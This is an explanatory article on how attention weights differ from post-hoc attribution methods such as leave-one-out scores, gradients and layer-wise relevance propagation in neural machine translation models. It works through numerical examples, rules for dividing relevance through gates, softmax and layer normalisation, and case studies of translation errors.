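# Relevance propagation and other post-hoc attribution methods for sequence-to-sequence models, compared with attention

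## What do attention weights and attribution scores each measure?

A sequence-to-sequence model is a neural network that turns one sequence into another. The standard example is machine translation, such as from English to French. An encoder converts the input into a series of vectors, and a decoder uses those vectors to produce the output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The finished translation doesn't show which input words the model relied on for each output word. Researchers commonly investigate this in two ways. They inspect the attention weights, which the model computes as it translates, or they compute attribution scores through a separate calculation on the trained model. Attention weights and attribution scores measure different things, although both are usually shown as similar-looking coloured grids of words against words, and either grid is easily taken as a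 picture of what the model used.

### From a sentence to the next token

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave an English-to-French model the sentence "You cannot bring your dog here." Suppose the decoder has written "Vous ne pouvez pas amener" and now has to pick the next token. The English sentence is the source, and the five French words already written are the prefix. Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, write the probability of a whole translation as a product of such steps:

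$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

At each step $t$, the model makes a separate prediction of the output token $y_t$, based on both the source $x$ and the prefix $y_{<t}$.

Early translation networks encoded the entire source sentence as one fixed-length vector, and their quality dropped on long sentences. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, kept one vector per source word instead. Their encoder is a pair of recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time and update a hidden state at each word. A hidden state is a vector computed inside the model for one position at one layer. One network runs left to right and the other right to left, and joining their two states at position $j$ gives the encoder state $h_j$.

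To write output word $i$, the decoder starts from its own previous hidden state $s_{i-1}$. A small network compares $s_{i-1}$ with each encoder state and returns a match score $e_{ij}$. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, turns them into attention weights, and the weights then average the encoder states into a context vector $c_i$:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(e_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(e_{ik})}, \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j$$

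The model computes the new decoder state $s_i$ from the previous decoder state, the context vector and the last word it generated, then uses $s_i$ to compute probabilities for the next word.

The Transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops the recurrent networks and moves information between positions by attention alone. It computes three vectors through learned linear maps: a query from the position that is gathering information, and a key and a value from each position that supplies it. The match between a query and a key sets the weight, and the values are what the layer averages. With the queries, keys and values stacked as the rows of matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the formula is

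$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. Dividing by its square root keeps the match scores from growing so large that training stalls.

This operation appears in three places. In the encoder, source positions attend to one another. In the decoder, each position attends to itself and to earlier ones. In cross-attention, the queries come from the decoder, and the keys and values come from the encoder's final hidden states. The original model has six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and each attention step has eight heads, which are copies that run in parallel with different learned maps. Every layer also has a small feed-forward network, and every step adds its input to its output, so information can bypass a layer's attention. After the last decoder layer, a linear map gives each token in the vocabulary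 a raw score, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### Reading an attention heat map

An attention heat map plots the cross-attention weights that the model already computes as it translates, with one row per output word and one column per source word. In the maps that Bahdanau and colleagues published, a brighter cell means a larger weight. For "European Economic Area", which their model translated as "zone économique européenne", the bright cells run against the diagonal because French puts the noun first. In another sentence, "the man" became "l'homme", and the row for "l'" has weight on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the French article depends on the noun after it. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that a weight reflects the importance of $h_j$, the encoder's state for source word $j$, in deciding the next decoder state and generating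 the output word.

An attention weight applies to the encoder state $h_j$, although its column is labelled with a word. "Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate" describes each encoder state as containing information about the whole source, with a focus on the words around position $j$. A weight of 0.6 in the "dog" column therefore means that 60% of the weighted average came from the state at "dog", but some of what that state carries may have come from "your" or "cannot". A Transformer with six encoder layers has many more chances for such blending, known as context mixing, before cross-attention begins.

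Each attention map also covers only one layer and head. The 2014 model has just one set of weights per output word, but the 2017 Transformer has 48 cross-attention maps for every sentence (six layers of eight heads), so anyone plotting its attention has to pick one map or average several.

The softmax makes the weights in each row non-negative and makes them sum to one. Even if the decoder chose a token almost entirely because of the prefix, the row would still distribute a full unit of weight over the source, and the map has no columns to show the prefix's influence. Because the weights can't be negative, the map also can't show that a source word counted against the chosen token. A large weight on a small value vector adds little to the average, which is one of several reasons why a word's weight can differ from its contribution.

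### Three choices behind an attribution score

An attribution score measures how much one input or hidden state contributed to a chosen later quantity, called the explained quantity. The score is defined only once three things are chosen: the input or hidden state, the explained quantity, and what counts as the absence of that input or state's influence. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) uses a closely related scheme to describe 26 methods that work by removing inputs. It also includes how a method removes an input and which model behaviour it explains, but its third choice is how the method summarises the effects of many removals in one score per input.

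Attribution scores can measure the influence of a source word, a prefix word, a hidden unit or one component of a word's vector. *Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a software library for attribution in text-generating models, computes a score for every input at every output step, including the prefix of words generated so far. In one example, a model translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch with "zijn" (his) instead of "haar" (her). At the step that produced "zijn", the source word "her" scored 0.21 and "teacher" 0.03. Among the Dutch words already written, "verliest" (loses) scored 0.18 and "leraar", the masculine word for teacher, 0.13. The scores therefore suggest that the model's earlier choice of a masculine noun influenced the pronoun, which a cross-attention map can't show because it covers only source words. The scores come from a gradient-based method, which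 measures how fast the output changes as an input changes slightly. This method gives one number for each component of a word's vector, and the example merges them by taking the length of the vector they form, so its scores have no sign.

The simplest attribution score to define is the leave-one-out score, the change in the explained quantity when one input is removed:

$$S(x_i) = q(x) - q(x_{\neg i})$$

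Here $q$ is the explained quantity, $x$ the full input, and $x_{\neg i}$ the input without item $i$. Yin and Neubig's version for translation removes a word from either the source or the prefix and leaves the other intact. Unlike an attention weight, the score can be negative. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to a film review classifier and found words whose removal improved its prediction, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".

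Removing a word also requires choosing what to put in its place, because a network expects a vector at every position. Both of these papers replace the missing word's vector with zeros. Covert and colleagues list other options, including a default value, an average over plausible replacements, and a separate model trained without the input. Each option measures something slightly different, so the scores can differ. Gradient methods avoid removal by measuring the effect of a very small change. Relevance propagation also avoids it, by passing an existing value backward through the network and dividing it among the inputs of each layer.

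### The same sentence with different explained quantities

A numerical example shows how much the choice of explained quantity matters. In the earlier example, the source is "You cannot bring your dog here" and the prefix is "Vous ne pouvez pas amener". The next word should be "votre", the polite form of "your", and the alternative is "ton", the familiar form. With invented logits of 4 for "votre" and 2 for "ton", and no other candidates, "votre" has a probability of 0.88. Removing the source word "your" lowers both logits by 3. Removing the prefix word "Vous" lowers the logit for "votre" by 1 and raises the logit for "ton" by 1, so both equal 3. The leave-one-out scores are as follows:

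| Explained quantity | Score of "your" | Score of "Vous" |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder state at "your" | not zero | exactly 0 |
| Logit of "votre" | 3 | 1 |
| Probability of "votre" | 0 | 0.38 |
| Logit of "votre" minus logit of "ton" | 0 | 2 |

Which word mattered? For the encoder state it can only be a source word, because the encoder never receives the prefix. For the logit it is mainly "your", and for the probability it is "Vous". All of these answers are correct. (In a real vocabulary "your" would also lift "votre" above thousands of unrelated words, so its effect on the probability would not be exactly zero.)

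The first row of the table matters because hidden states are themselves worth explaining. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Liu and colleagues (2017) list the states of a recurrent translation model and the words that can influence each one. The left-to-right encoder state at "your" depends only on "You cannot bring your", while the right-to-left state depends only on "your" and the words after it. A decoder state depends on the whole source sentence and the target words generated so far. An attention map links source words to output words but doesn't score how much each word contributed to these hidden states.

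The gap between the logit and the probability is a general property of the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, work it out for gradients. If $z_k$ are the logits and $p_k$ the probabilities, their result for the effect of an input $x$ on the probability of candidate $c$ can be written as

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial x} = p_c \left( \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial x} - \sum_k p_k \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x} \right)$$

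The sum is the probability-weighted average rate at which the logits rise, so a candidate gains probability only if its own logit rises faster than that average. If the input raises every logit at the same rate, the bracket is zero, however large that rate is. That work is about image classifiers, but a translation model also ends in a softmax.

Yin and Neubig found a similar contrast in a real model. When they asked why it predicted "votre", a gradient-based method highlighted only words in the English source. When they asked why it predicted "votre" instead of "ton", the method also highlighted the French words "Vous" and "pouvez". In the second case, the explained quantity is the difference between two outputs, and only this attribution reflects the choice of politeness.

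Researchers disagree about whether to attribute probabilities or logits. Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, partly because two networks can give identical probabilities near an input while their logits respond to it quite differently. They prefer logits for methods whose gradients shrink towards zero when the model is nearly certain. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) argues for logits, using an example in which the logit is the sum of two inputs and the output is 0.5 when both are 0. If the first input is 50 and the second is 0, the output rises to almost 1 and the first input gets the full score of 0.5. If both are 100, the output is still almost 1 and each input gets 0.25, so the first input's score halves even though its contribution to the logit has doubled.

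Experiments have not settled whether attribution methods should explain logits or probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports better results on logits for methods that accumulate gradients along a path, better results on probabilities for another family, and fluctuating results between the two for plain gradient methods. It also criticizes work in the field for often failing to distinguish them. This is the more serious problem for readers, who cannot interpret a score without knowing which quantity it explains.

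### Post-hoc, faithful and plausible

Attribution methods of this kind are post-hoc, so they explain a model after training without changing it. A leave-one-out score requires extra runs on changed inputs but doesn't change the model's parameters. In *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) point out that such methods therefore cannot harm the model's performance. Madsen and colleagues class attention as intrinsic, meaning the explanation comes from the model's own architecture.

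*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that claims of inherent interpretability need checking like any other, and that explanations from models described this way should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. By this standard, attention is not necessarily more trustworthy than attribution scores just because the model uses the attention weights. The paper also distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its output, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

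They illustrate the difference with an imaginary system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the maps that highlight content words and would make better decisions, although the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. They therefore want tests of faithfulness to exclude human judgement. People cannot tell by looking whether a map is faithful, because they would have to understand the model already, and then they would not need the map.

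By this standard, the first attention maps' agreement with linguistic intuition was evidence only of plausibility. The row for "l'" looks right to anyone who knows French, but it would look just as right if the model had picked the article in some other way. The same applies to attribution scores. It is plausible that the masculine Dutch noun caused the error, but showing that it did requires a further test. Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any method to pass every such test, since an explanation simplifies the model and must go wrong on some inputs. They instead call for measuring how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs.

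## How does relevance propagation trace a hidden state back to the words behind it?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes a value backward through a network one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) developed it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* to show which pixels had led an image classifier to its answer. Two years later, Ding and colleagues adapted it to translation, scoring words instead of pixels and explaining the model's hidden states as well as the word it was about to generate.

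### Conservation

Each number in a hidden state is the value of one neuron. Bach and colleagues assign a relevance to every neuron, beginning with the output neuron, whose relevance is simply its value $f(x)$. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that fed into it, in portions that add up to the amount it had. A neuron that feeds several others adds up the portions it gets from them. The total therefore stays the same at every layer:

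$$f(x) = \dots = \sum_{k} R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_{i} R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_{i} R_i^{(1)}$$

Here $R_i^{(l)}$ is the relevance of neuron $i$ at layer $l$, and layer 1 is the input. This requirement is called conservation. It is useful because the input scores then add up to the explained quantity, whereas leave-one-out scores generally don't.

Conservation does not settle how to divide the relevance at each step. Bach and colleagues are open about this. They define LRP as a set of constraints, and many different divisions satisfy them. The one they propose follows the forward computation. If neuron $j$ adds up weighted inputs $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$, then input $i$ gets the same share of the relevance as it had of the sum:

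$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_h z_{hj}} \, R_j$$

An input that supplied 60% of the sum gets 60% of the relevance, and one whose contribution has the opposite sign from the sum gets a negative share.

### A two-layer example

Take a network with two inputs, $u_1 = 1$ and $u_2 = 2$, two neurons in the middle and one output. It has no activation functions and no biases:

$$z_1 = u_1 + u_2 = 3, \qquad z_2 = 2u_1 - 0.5u_2 = 1, \qquad v = z_1 + 2z_2 = 5$$

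The relevance of the output is its value, 5. $z_1$ contributed 3 of this and $2z_2$ contributed 2, so $z_1$ gets a relevance of 3 and $z_2$ gets 2. $u_1$ contributed 1 to $z_1$ and $u_2$ contributed 2, so $z_1$ passes those amounts back to them. The value of $z_2$ is 1, made up of 2 from $u_1$ and −1 from $u_2$. Its relevance is twice its value, so it passes back twice those amounts, 4 to $u_1$ and −2 to $u_2$. In total, $u_1$ gets 1 + 4 = 5 and $u_2$ gets 2 − 2 = 0.

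Removing each input in turn gives the same answer. With $u_1$ set to zero, $z_1$ is 2, $z_2$ is −1 and the output drops from 5 to 0. With $u_2$ set to zero, $z_1$ is 1, $z_2$ is 2 and the output is still 5. Substituting the first two equations into the third gives $v = 5u_1$, because $u_2$ cancels out. In a purely linear network, the relevance of an input is its overall coefficient times its value, which is also how much the output drops when that input is set to zero.

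Now suppose that each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of the weighted inputs. Then $z_2$ passes two thirds of its relevance to $u_1$ and one third to $u_2$, and the final scores are 2.33 for $u_1$ and 2.67 for $u_2$. They still add up to 5, so conservation holds. But $u_2$ now looks more important than $u_1$, even though $u_2$ has no effect on the output. Bach and colleagues use a rule of this type to warn that conservation doesn't guarantee a meaningful result.

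Real networks also apply an activation function to each sum, and LRP passes relevance through it unchanged. A common one, the ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If the two middle neurons had ReLUs, their values would still be 3 and 1, so the relevances would still be 5 and 0. But the leave-one-out score of $u_1$ would change to 3, because without $u_1$ the second neuron would be 0 instead of −1, and the output would fall only to 2. The two methods can differ in a nonlinear network because LRP divides up the output of a single run, while a leave-one-out score compares two runs.

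### From neurons to words

Ding and colleagues worked with a recurrent translation model of the Bahdanau type. They treat everything it computes for one sentence pair as a single graph of neurons, running from the vectors of the source and prefix words up to the vector for the next output word. Once the model has finished translating, their algorithm has four steps:

1. For every connection from a neuron $u$ to a neuron $v$, compute a weight ratio, which is the share of $v$ that came from $u$.
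2. Pick a hidden state to explain, and set the relevance of each of its neurons to that neuron's own value.
3. Go backward through the graph. The relevance of an earlier neuron is the sum, over all the neurons it feeds, of the weight ratio times the relevance of the neuron it feeds.
4. At the word vectors, add up the results for each word.

In symbols, with $W_{u,v}$ for the weight of a connection and $\text{OUT}(u)$ for the neurons that $u$ feeds, the first and third steps are

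$$w_{u \to v} = \frac{W_{u,v}\,u}{\sum_{u'} W_{u',v}\,u'}, \qquad r_{u \leftarrow v} = \sum_{z \in \text{OUT}(u)} w_{u \to z}\, r_{z \leftarrow v}$$

The weight ratios are the shares from the rule of Bach and colleagues, and they can be negative or greater than 1. In the example, the ratios from $u_1$ and $u_2$ to $z_2$ are 2 and −1. Where a layer takes the larger of two values, the larger one gets a ratio of 1 and the other gets 0.

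The quantity $r$ is the neuron-level relevance, which links one number in a word's vector to one number in the hidden state. Readers want a score for the whole word, so the fourth step adds up every pair of numbers to get the vector-level relevance:

$$R_{\mathbf{u} \leftarrow \mathbf{v}} = \sum_{v \in \mathbf{v}} \sum_{u \in \mathbf{u}} r_{u \leftarrow v}$$

Bold letters stand for vectors. Unlike attention weights, the relevance scores can be negative, and their total equals the sum of the numbers in the hidden state.

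That last step loses information. In the earlier two-layer example, we can treat the middle layer as a hidden state with the values 3 and 1, and the inputs as two words with one number each. The first neuron gives the words relevances of 1 and 2, and the second gives them 2 and −1. Summed over both neurons, the vector-level relevances are 3 for the first word and 1 for the second. For the output $v$, which weights the second neuron double, the relevances were 5 and 0. For the output $z_1 - z_2$, they would be −1 and 3, so the second word would have the higher relevance.

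So a word's share in forming a state is not the same as its share in the final prediction, which depends on how later layers use the state. Those layers need not give equal weight to all the numbers in it. A word's effects on different neurons can also cancel out in the sum. If a word raised one neuron by 10 and lowered another by 10, its vector-level relevance would be zero, even though it had changed the state a great deal.

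Attention weights cost nothing extra. Relevance involves every neuron in the network, and Ding and colleagues put the time at

$$O(|G| \times |\mathcal{V}| \times O_{\max})$$

where $|G|$ is the number of neurons, $|\mathcal{V}|$ the number of hidden states to explain and $O_{\max}$ the largest number of neurons that any one neuron feeds. Explaining twice as many states takes twice as long. They suggest running the work in parallel on graphics processors and storing intermediate results. This is still quite cheap next to leave-one-out scores, which need a fresh run of the model for every word removed. *THUMT* (2017), a translation toolkit from Tsinghua University, where Ding and colleagues also worked, came with a tool for computing relevance between hidden layers and words.

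### Small denominators and the epsilon rule

The denominator of a weight ratio is a sum, which can be close to zero even when its terms are large. Bach and colleagues point out that relevance can then grow without limit.

Suppose a neuron has weighted inputs of 2 and −1.99, which add up to 0.01. In a linear network, a neuron with such a small value would have correspondingly little relevance to pass on, so the large ratios of its inputs to their sum would cause no problem. But a sigmoid activation function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, turns 0.01 into roughly 0.5. If the neuron's relevance is also 0.5, its first input gets 100 and its second gets −99.5. These add up to 0.5, as conservation requires, but a heat map would show two enormous opposing influences on an ordinary neuron.

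The epsilon rule prevents this by pushing the denominator away from zero:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(z_j)} \, R_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the neuron's whole sum, including any bias, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the two shares shrink to 4.76 and −4.74. Their total is about 0.02 instead of 0.5, because the stabiliser has absorbed the rest. A larger $\varepsilon$ makes the scores more stable but conserves less relevance, and Bach and colleagues note that a very large value absorbs all of it. Biases also absorb relevance, because they add a constant to the sum that doesn't come from any input.

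In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) divide the stabiliser's share of the relevance equally among the inputs, and in one variant they do the same with the bias's share. This restores the total, but it also gives relevance to inputs that may have contributed nothing. The weight ratio in Ding and colleagues' paper has no stabiliser.

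### How should a product be divided?

Recurrent networks multiply values as well as adding them. The model of Ding and colleagues uses gated recurrent units (GRUs), and many others use long short-term memory (LSTM) networks. Both types use gates to control what information they keep. A gate is a sigmoid neuron whose output is multiplied by another value, called the signal. An output of 0 blocks the signal, and an output of 1 lets it through.

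Suppose a gate is 0.5 and its signal is −0.4, so that their product is −0.2, and we want to divide a relevance of −0.2 between them. If the two had been added, each would have supplied an identifiable amount. In a product neither does, because setting either one to zero wipes out the whole result. A leave-one-out score would give −0.2 to both, which is twice what there is to divide. Researchers have used or tested at least four rules:

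| Rule | Gate (0.5) | Signal (−0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues: each value divided by the sum of the two | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| The same with absolute values | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Equal split | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Arras and colleagues: everything to the signal | 0 | −0.2 |

Every row adds up to −0.2, so conservation gives no reason to prefer one rule over another. Yet the rules differ on which factor mattered more, by how much, and even in which direction. A relevance map of a recurrent model therefore depends partly on how the rule was designed, and two people could apply "LRP" to the same model and sentence and get different maps.

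Some choices are less reasonable than others, though. Ding and colleagues applied their rule for sums to products, so here it divides by 0.5 + (−0.4) = 0.1, a number the multiplication doesn't use. The signal is the only reason the product is negative, yet it gets a positive score. If the signal were −0.6 instead of −0.4, both scores would change sign, to +1.5 for the gate and −1.8 for the signal. At −0.5, the rule would divide by zero.

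Arras and colleagues instead assign all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reason that the gate has already affected the result in the forward pass. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product receives little relevance from the layer above, and the signal can receive no more than that. *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphological agreement* (2018) expresses the same idea by treating gates as weights that change from one time step to the next, rather than as neurons.

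Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) add a mathematical argument in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*. They model the relevance of the product as a constant times the gate's sigmoid times the signal's tanh (an activation function that ranges from −1 to 1), and look for the nearest point where this would be zero. A sigmoid never reaches zero, so they set the signal to zero and leave the gate unchanged. Relative to that point, the whole change is due to the signal. The result is exact if the signal has a ReLU or no activation function, but only approximate with the usual tanh. It also depends on choosing the nearest zero as the baseline, and other choices are possible.

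Experiments separate the rules more clearly. Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, trained tiny LSTMs, with one memory cell each, to pick two marked numbers out of a sequence and either add them or subtract the second from the first. The correct scores are known here, since each marked number's relevance should rise and fall with what it contributes to the answer and the rest of the sequence should get none. The figures below are averages over 50 trained models:

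| Task and rule | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number | Share of relevance on the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, Ding and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Addition, everything to the signal | 1.00 | 1.00 | 99.95% |
| Subtraction, Ding and colleagues | 0.03 | −0.08 | 15% |
| Subtraction, everything to the signal | 0.99 | −0.99 | 99.3% |

For subtraction, the second correlation should be −1. Ding and colleagues' rule failed both tasks almost completely, even though the network has only one memory cell and the answer is just a sum or difference. The equal split and the absolute-value rule also did poorly. On a film review classifier, deleting the words that Ding's rule scored highest hurt accuracy only slightly more than deleting random words, while the signal rule did nearly as well as leave-one-out scores.

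The people who ran these tests had proposed the winning rule, and they used LSTMs, not GRU translation models. Still, the gap is very large, and numerical instability may explain it. The sigmoid example above shows how relevance can grow very large when it passes through a gate. In *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, the rule of Ding and colleagues needed an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 to be numerically stable on the film reviews, compared with 0.001 for the others.

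But the signal rule can miss an input that matters only because it opens a gate, as the same paper shows. A simplified LSTM, with no forget or output gates, learned to predict the score in a simple game where coins count only after the player has picked up a moneybag. The network stored whether the player had the moneybag and used this to open the gate that let coins be counted. Because the rule gives all relevance to the signal, the coins got relevance and the moneybag got none, although the score would have been zero without it. Both the equal split and the rule of Ding and colleagues gave the moneybag relevance. Arras and colleagues also found that the signal rule's results on the arithmetic tasks got worse with more memory cells, possibly because larger networks store some of the numbers in their gates.

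The signal rule could miss a word like "not" for the same reason, but it didn't in the film review classifier. When the model classified phrases like "not good" as negative, the negation had an average relevance of 2.5 towards that classification and the positive word had −1.4. A word that modifies others can evidently also act through the signals, but it isn't guaranteed to.

Attention raises the same problem because it multiplies encoder states by weights. Those weights depend on the previous decoder state, and so on the prefix, but Ding and colleagues list only source words as possible influences on the context vector. This in effect treats the weights as fixed, much as the signal rule treats gates, so the context vector's scores omit any influence the prefix has by redirecting attention.

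### Four translation errors

Ding and colleagues applied their method to a Chinese-to-English model trained on 1.25 million sentence pairs. For individual test sentences, they plotted the attention weights beside each word's relevance to the context vector, the decoder state and the vector for the output word.

In one translation, the model wrote "my visit", and for "visit" the largest attention weight was on the matching Chinese word, "canbai". Relevance for the context vector was mostly consistent with this, but was also high for the next word, "shi" (is). For the decoder state, nearly every word had high relevance. For the output word's vector, "canbai" was important again, and so was "my", the English word already written, which an attention map doesn't show.

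In one translation error, the source sentence meant that President Musharraf of Pakistan had won votes of confidence in the senate and the house, but the model stopped after "senate". At that point attention was on "zhong", which Ding and colleagues gloss as "house", so the attention map alone would suggest that the model was about to translate the missing word. In the relevance for the context vector, however, the source's end-of-sentence marker counted for more. In the relevance for the output word's vector, that marker and the word "senate" were dominant.

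Context mixing could explain this mismatch, if the encoder state at "zhong" carried information from the end marker. Alternatively, the rule for products may have distorted the scores. Ding and colleagues don't test which explanation is correct.

The model translated a second sentence as "in the history of the history of the history of the americans". When it generated "history" for the second time, the most relevant words were the Chinese for "American" and "history" and the English "the" just before it. Ding and colleagues conclude that the repetition came partly from wrong attention and partly from the English words already generated.

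In another case, the source said that an important topic of a meeting was cross-Atlantic relations, and the model wrote that a key topic "is to forge ahead". Nothing in the source corresponds to "forge". Attention pointed to "kuadaxiyang" (cross-Atlantic), the word the model should have translated. Relevance was spread over several source and target words. Ding and colleagues say the model is more likely to produce unrelated words when this happens, but they give no counts. They also found that most words have high relevance for the decoder state in most sentences, so only a comparison with correct translations would show whether a wide spread in the output word's vector is a warning sign.

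The lost negation is the most serious of the four errors, and relevance explains it least. The source meant that there could be no talk of development without solving the problem of subsistence, but the model wrote "we will talk about development". When the model generated "about", the negation "bu" (not) ranked highest in both attention and relevance. Ding and colleagues suggest that "will talk", which the model had already generated, mainly determined the next word. That may well be right, but the scores don't show it.

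All of this evidence comes from case studies. Ding and colleagues report no quantitative test of their scores, and Arras and colleagues describe the method as "validated only visually". This was normal at the time. *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), a survey of the field, notes that such visualisations were often evaluated only with qualitative examples. A simple check would have been to change "will talk" in the prefix and see whether the negation came back. Without such checks, and given how badly the product rule did on simple arithmetic, the individual scores are weak evidence about why these translations went wrong. The general claim that the prefix influences the next word is much safer, because the decoder takes the previous words as input.

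Even perfectly accurate scores would not explain the negation case, because they were computed for the output word's vector, and a word can contribute heavily to that vector without raising the logit of its own translation. To explain why the model chose "about", one would have to start the backward pass from the logit of "about", as Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019) did for the words of a summary in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*. One would start from the difference between the two logits to explain why the model chose "about" over "not".

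## What must change before relevance propagation works in a Transformer?

The rules in the previous section suit neurons that sum weighted inputs and apply an activation function to the result. A Transformer has many such neurons, but it also uses four operations that the rules don't handle well: the softmax, the multiplication of attention weights by values, layer normalisation and residual connections. Researchers have proposed several ways to pass relevance through these operations, and the choice of method can greatly change the scores for the same computation.

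### Where the original rules fail

As an example, consider one attention step over two positions. The attention logits, which are the match scores that go into the softmax, are ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. The softmax turns them into attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The values are 2 and 4, so the output is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5. We want to divide a relevance of 2.5 among everything that went into this output.

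The softmax is the first obstacle. The weight of 0.75 comes from 3/(3 + 1), which isn't a sum of one term per match score, so it can't be directly divided into a share for each score. The softmax also gives nonzero outputs when all its inputs are zero. Two match scores of 0 would give weights of 0.5 each, which can't be attributed to either score.

The second obstacle is that both factors in the product of weights and values depend on the input. If we hold the weights fixed and apply the original rule to the values, the values get relevances of 1.5 and 1.0, and the weights get the same if we hold the values fixed instead. Doing both turns a total relevance of 2.5 into 5. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that this doubling happens in any such matrix product.

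Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a set of numbers and divides the result by their standard deviation. If all the inputs double, so does the standard deviation, and the output hardly changes. This defeats gradient × input, a simple method that multiplies each input by the rate at which the output changes with it. Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out how much relevance gradient × input passes from the outputs $y$ of the normalisation to its inputs $x$:

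$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right) \sum_i R(y_i)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.000001, only about a millionth of the relevance gets through.

Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, cause the least trouble. They break the assumption that each layer feeds only the next one, but they are still sums, so the original rule applies. If a hidden state is 3 and the attention layer adds 1 to it, the rule gives three quarters of the relevance to the old state and one quarter to the attention layer. As with other sums, if the two terms nearly cancel, dividing by their total can make the relevance scores very large.

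### Counting only positive contributions

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to the Transformer to find which attention heads mattered, and stopped the backward pass at the encoder layer under study. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (Voita, Sennrich and Titov, 2020) propagated relevance all the way back to the source and prefix tokens and gave rules for the difficult operations.

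For ordinary layers they use the alpha-beta rule, which separates the positive and negative inputs to each neuron:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = \left(\alpha \, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-}\right) R_j, \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

As before, $z_{ij}$ is the weighted input from neuron $i$ to neuron $j$. Plus and minus signs mark its positive and negative parts, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their totals. Voita and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 and $\beta$ to 0, so only positive inputs get relevance and opposing inputs cannot cancel in the denominator. For the neuron with inputs of 2 and −1.99, the first gets all the relevance and the second gets none, whereas the original rule gave 100 and −99.5. Every share also lies between 0 and 1, which suited their aim of measuring what proportions of a prediction came from the source and the prefix.

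The rule does this by discarding negative contributions. In the two-layer example of the previous section, the positive-only rule gives the first input 3 and the second input 2. Conservation holds, but the second input gets 40% of the credit even though its positive and negative influences cancel out, leaving the output unchanged. Voita and colleagues chose these settings by looking at heat maps. They write that equal values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ "do not lead to reasonable contribution patterns", which is a judgement of plausibility, not faithfulness.

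For the softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections, they use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function by a constant plus one linear term per input. With zero as the reference point, the contribution of input $i$ to output $j$ is

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f_j(0) + \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_i} \, x_i$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. The first term divides the constant equally among them. Applied to a residual connection, the formula simply returns the two numbers that the connection adds. For the first attention weight in our example, the constant is 0.5, so each match score gets 0.25. The linear term adds 0.21 for the first score and nothing for the second, which makes 0.46 and 0.25. The second match score therefore gets about a third of the first weight's relevance, although its own value is 0.

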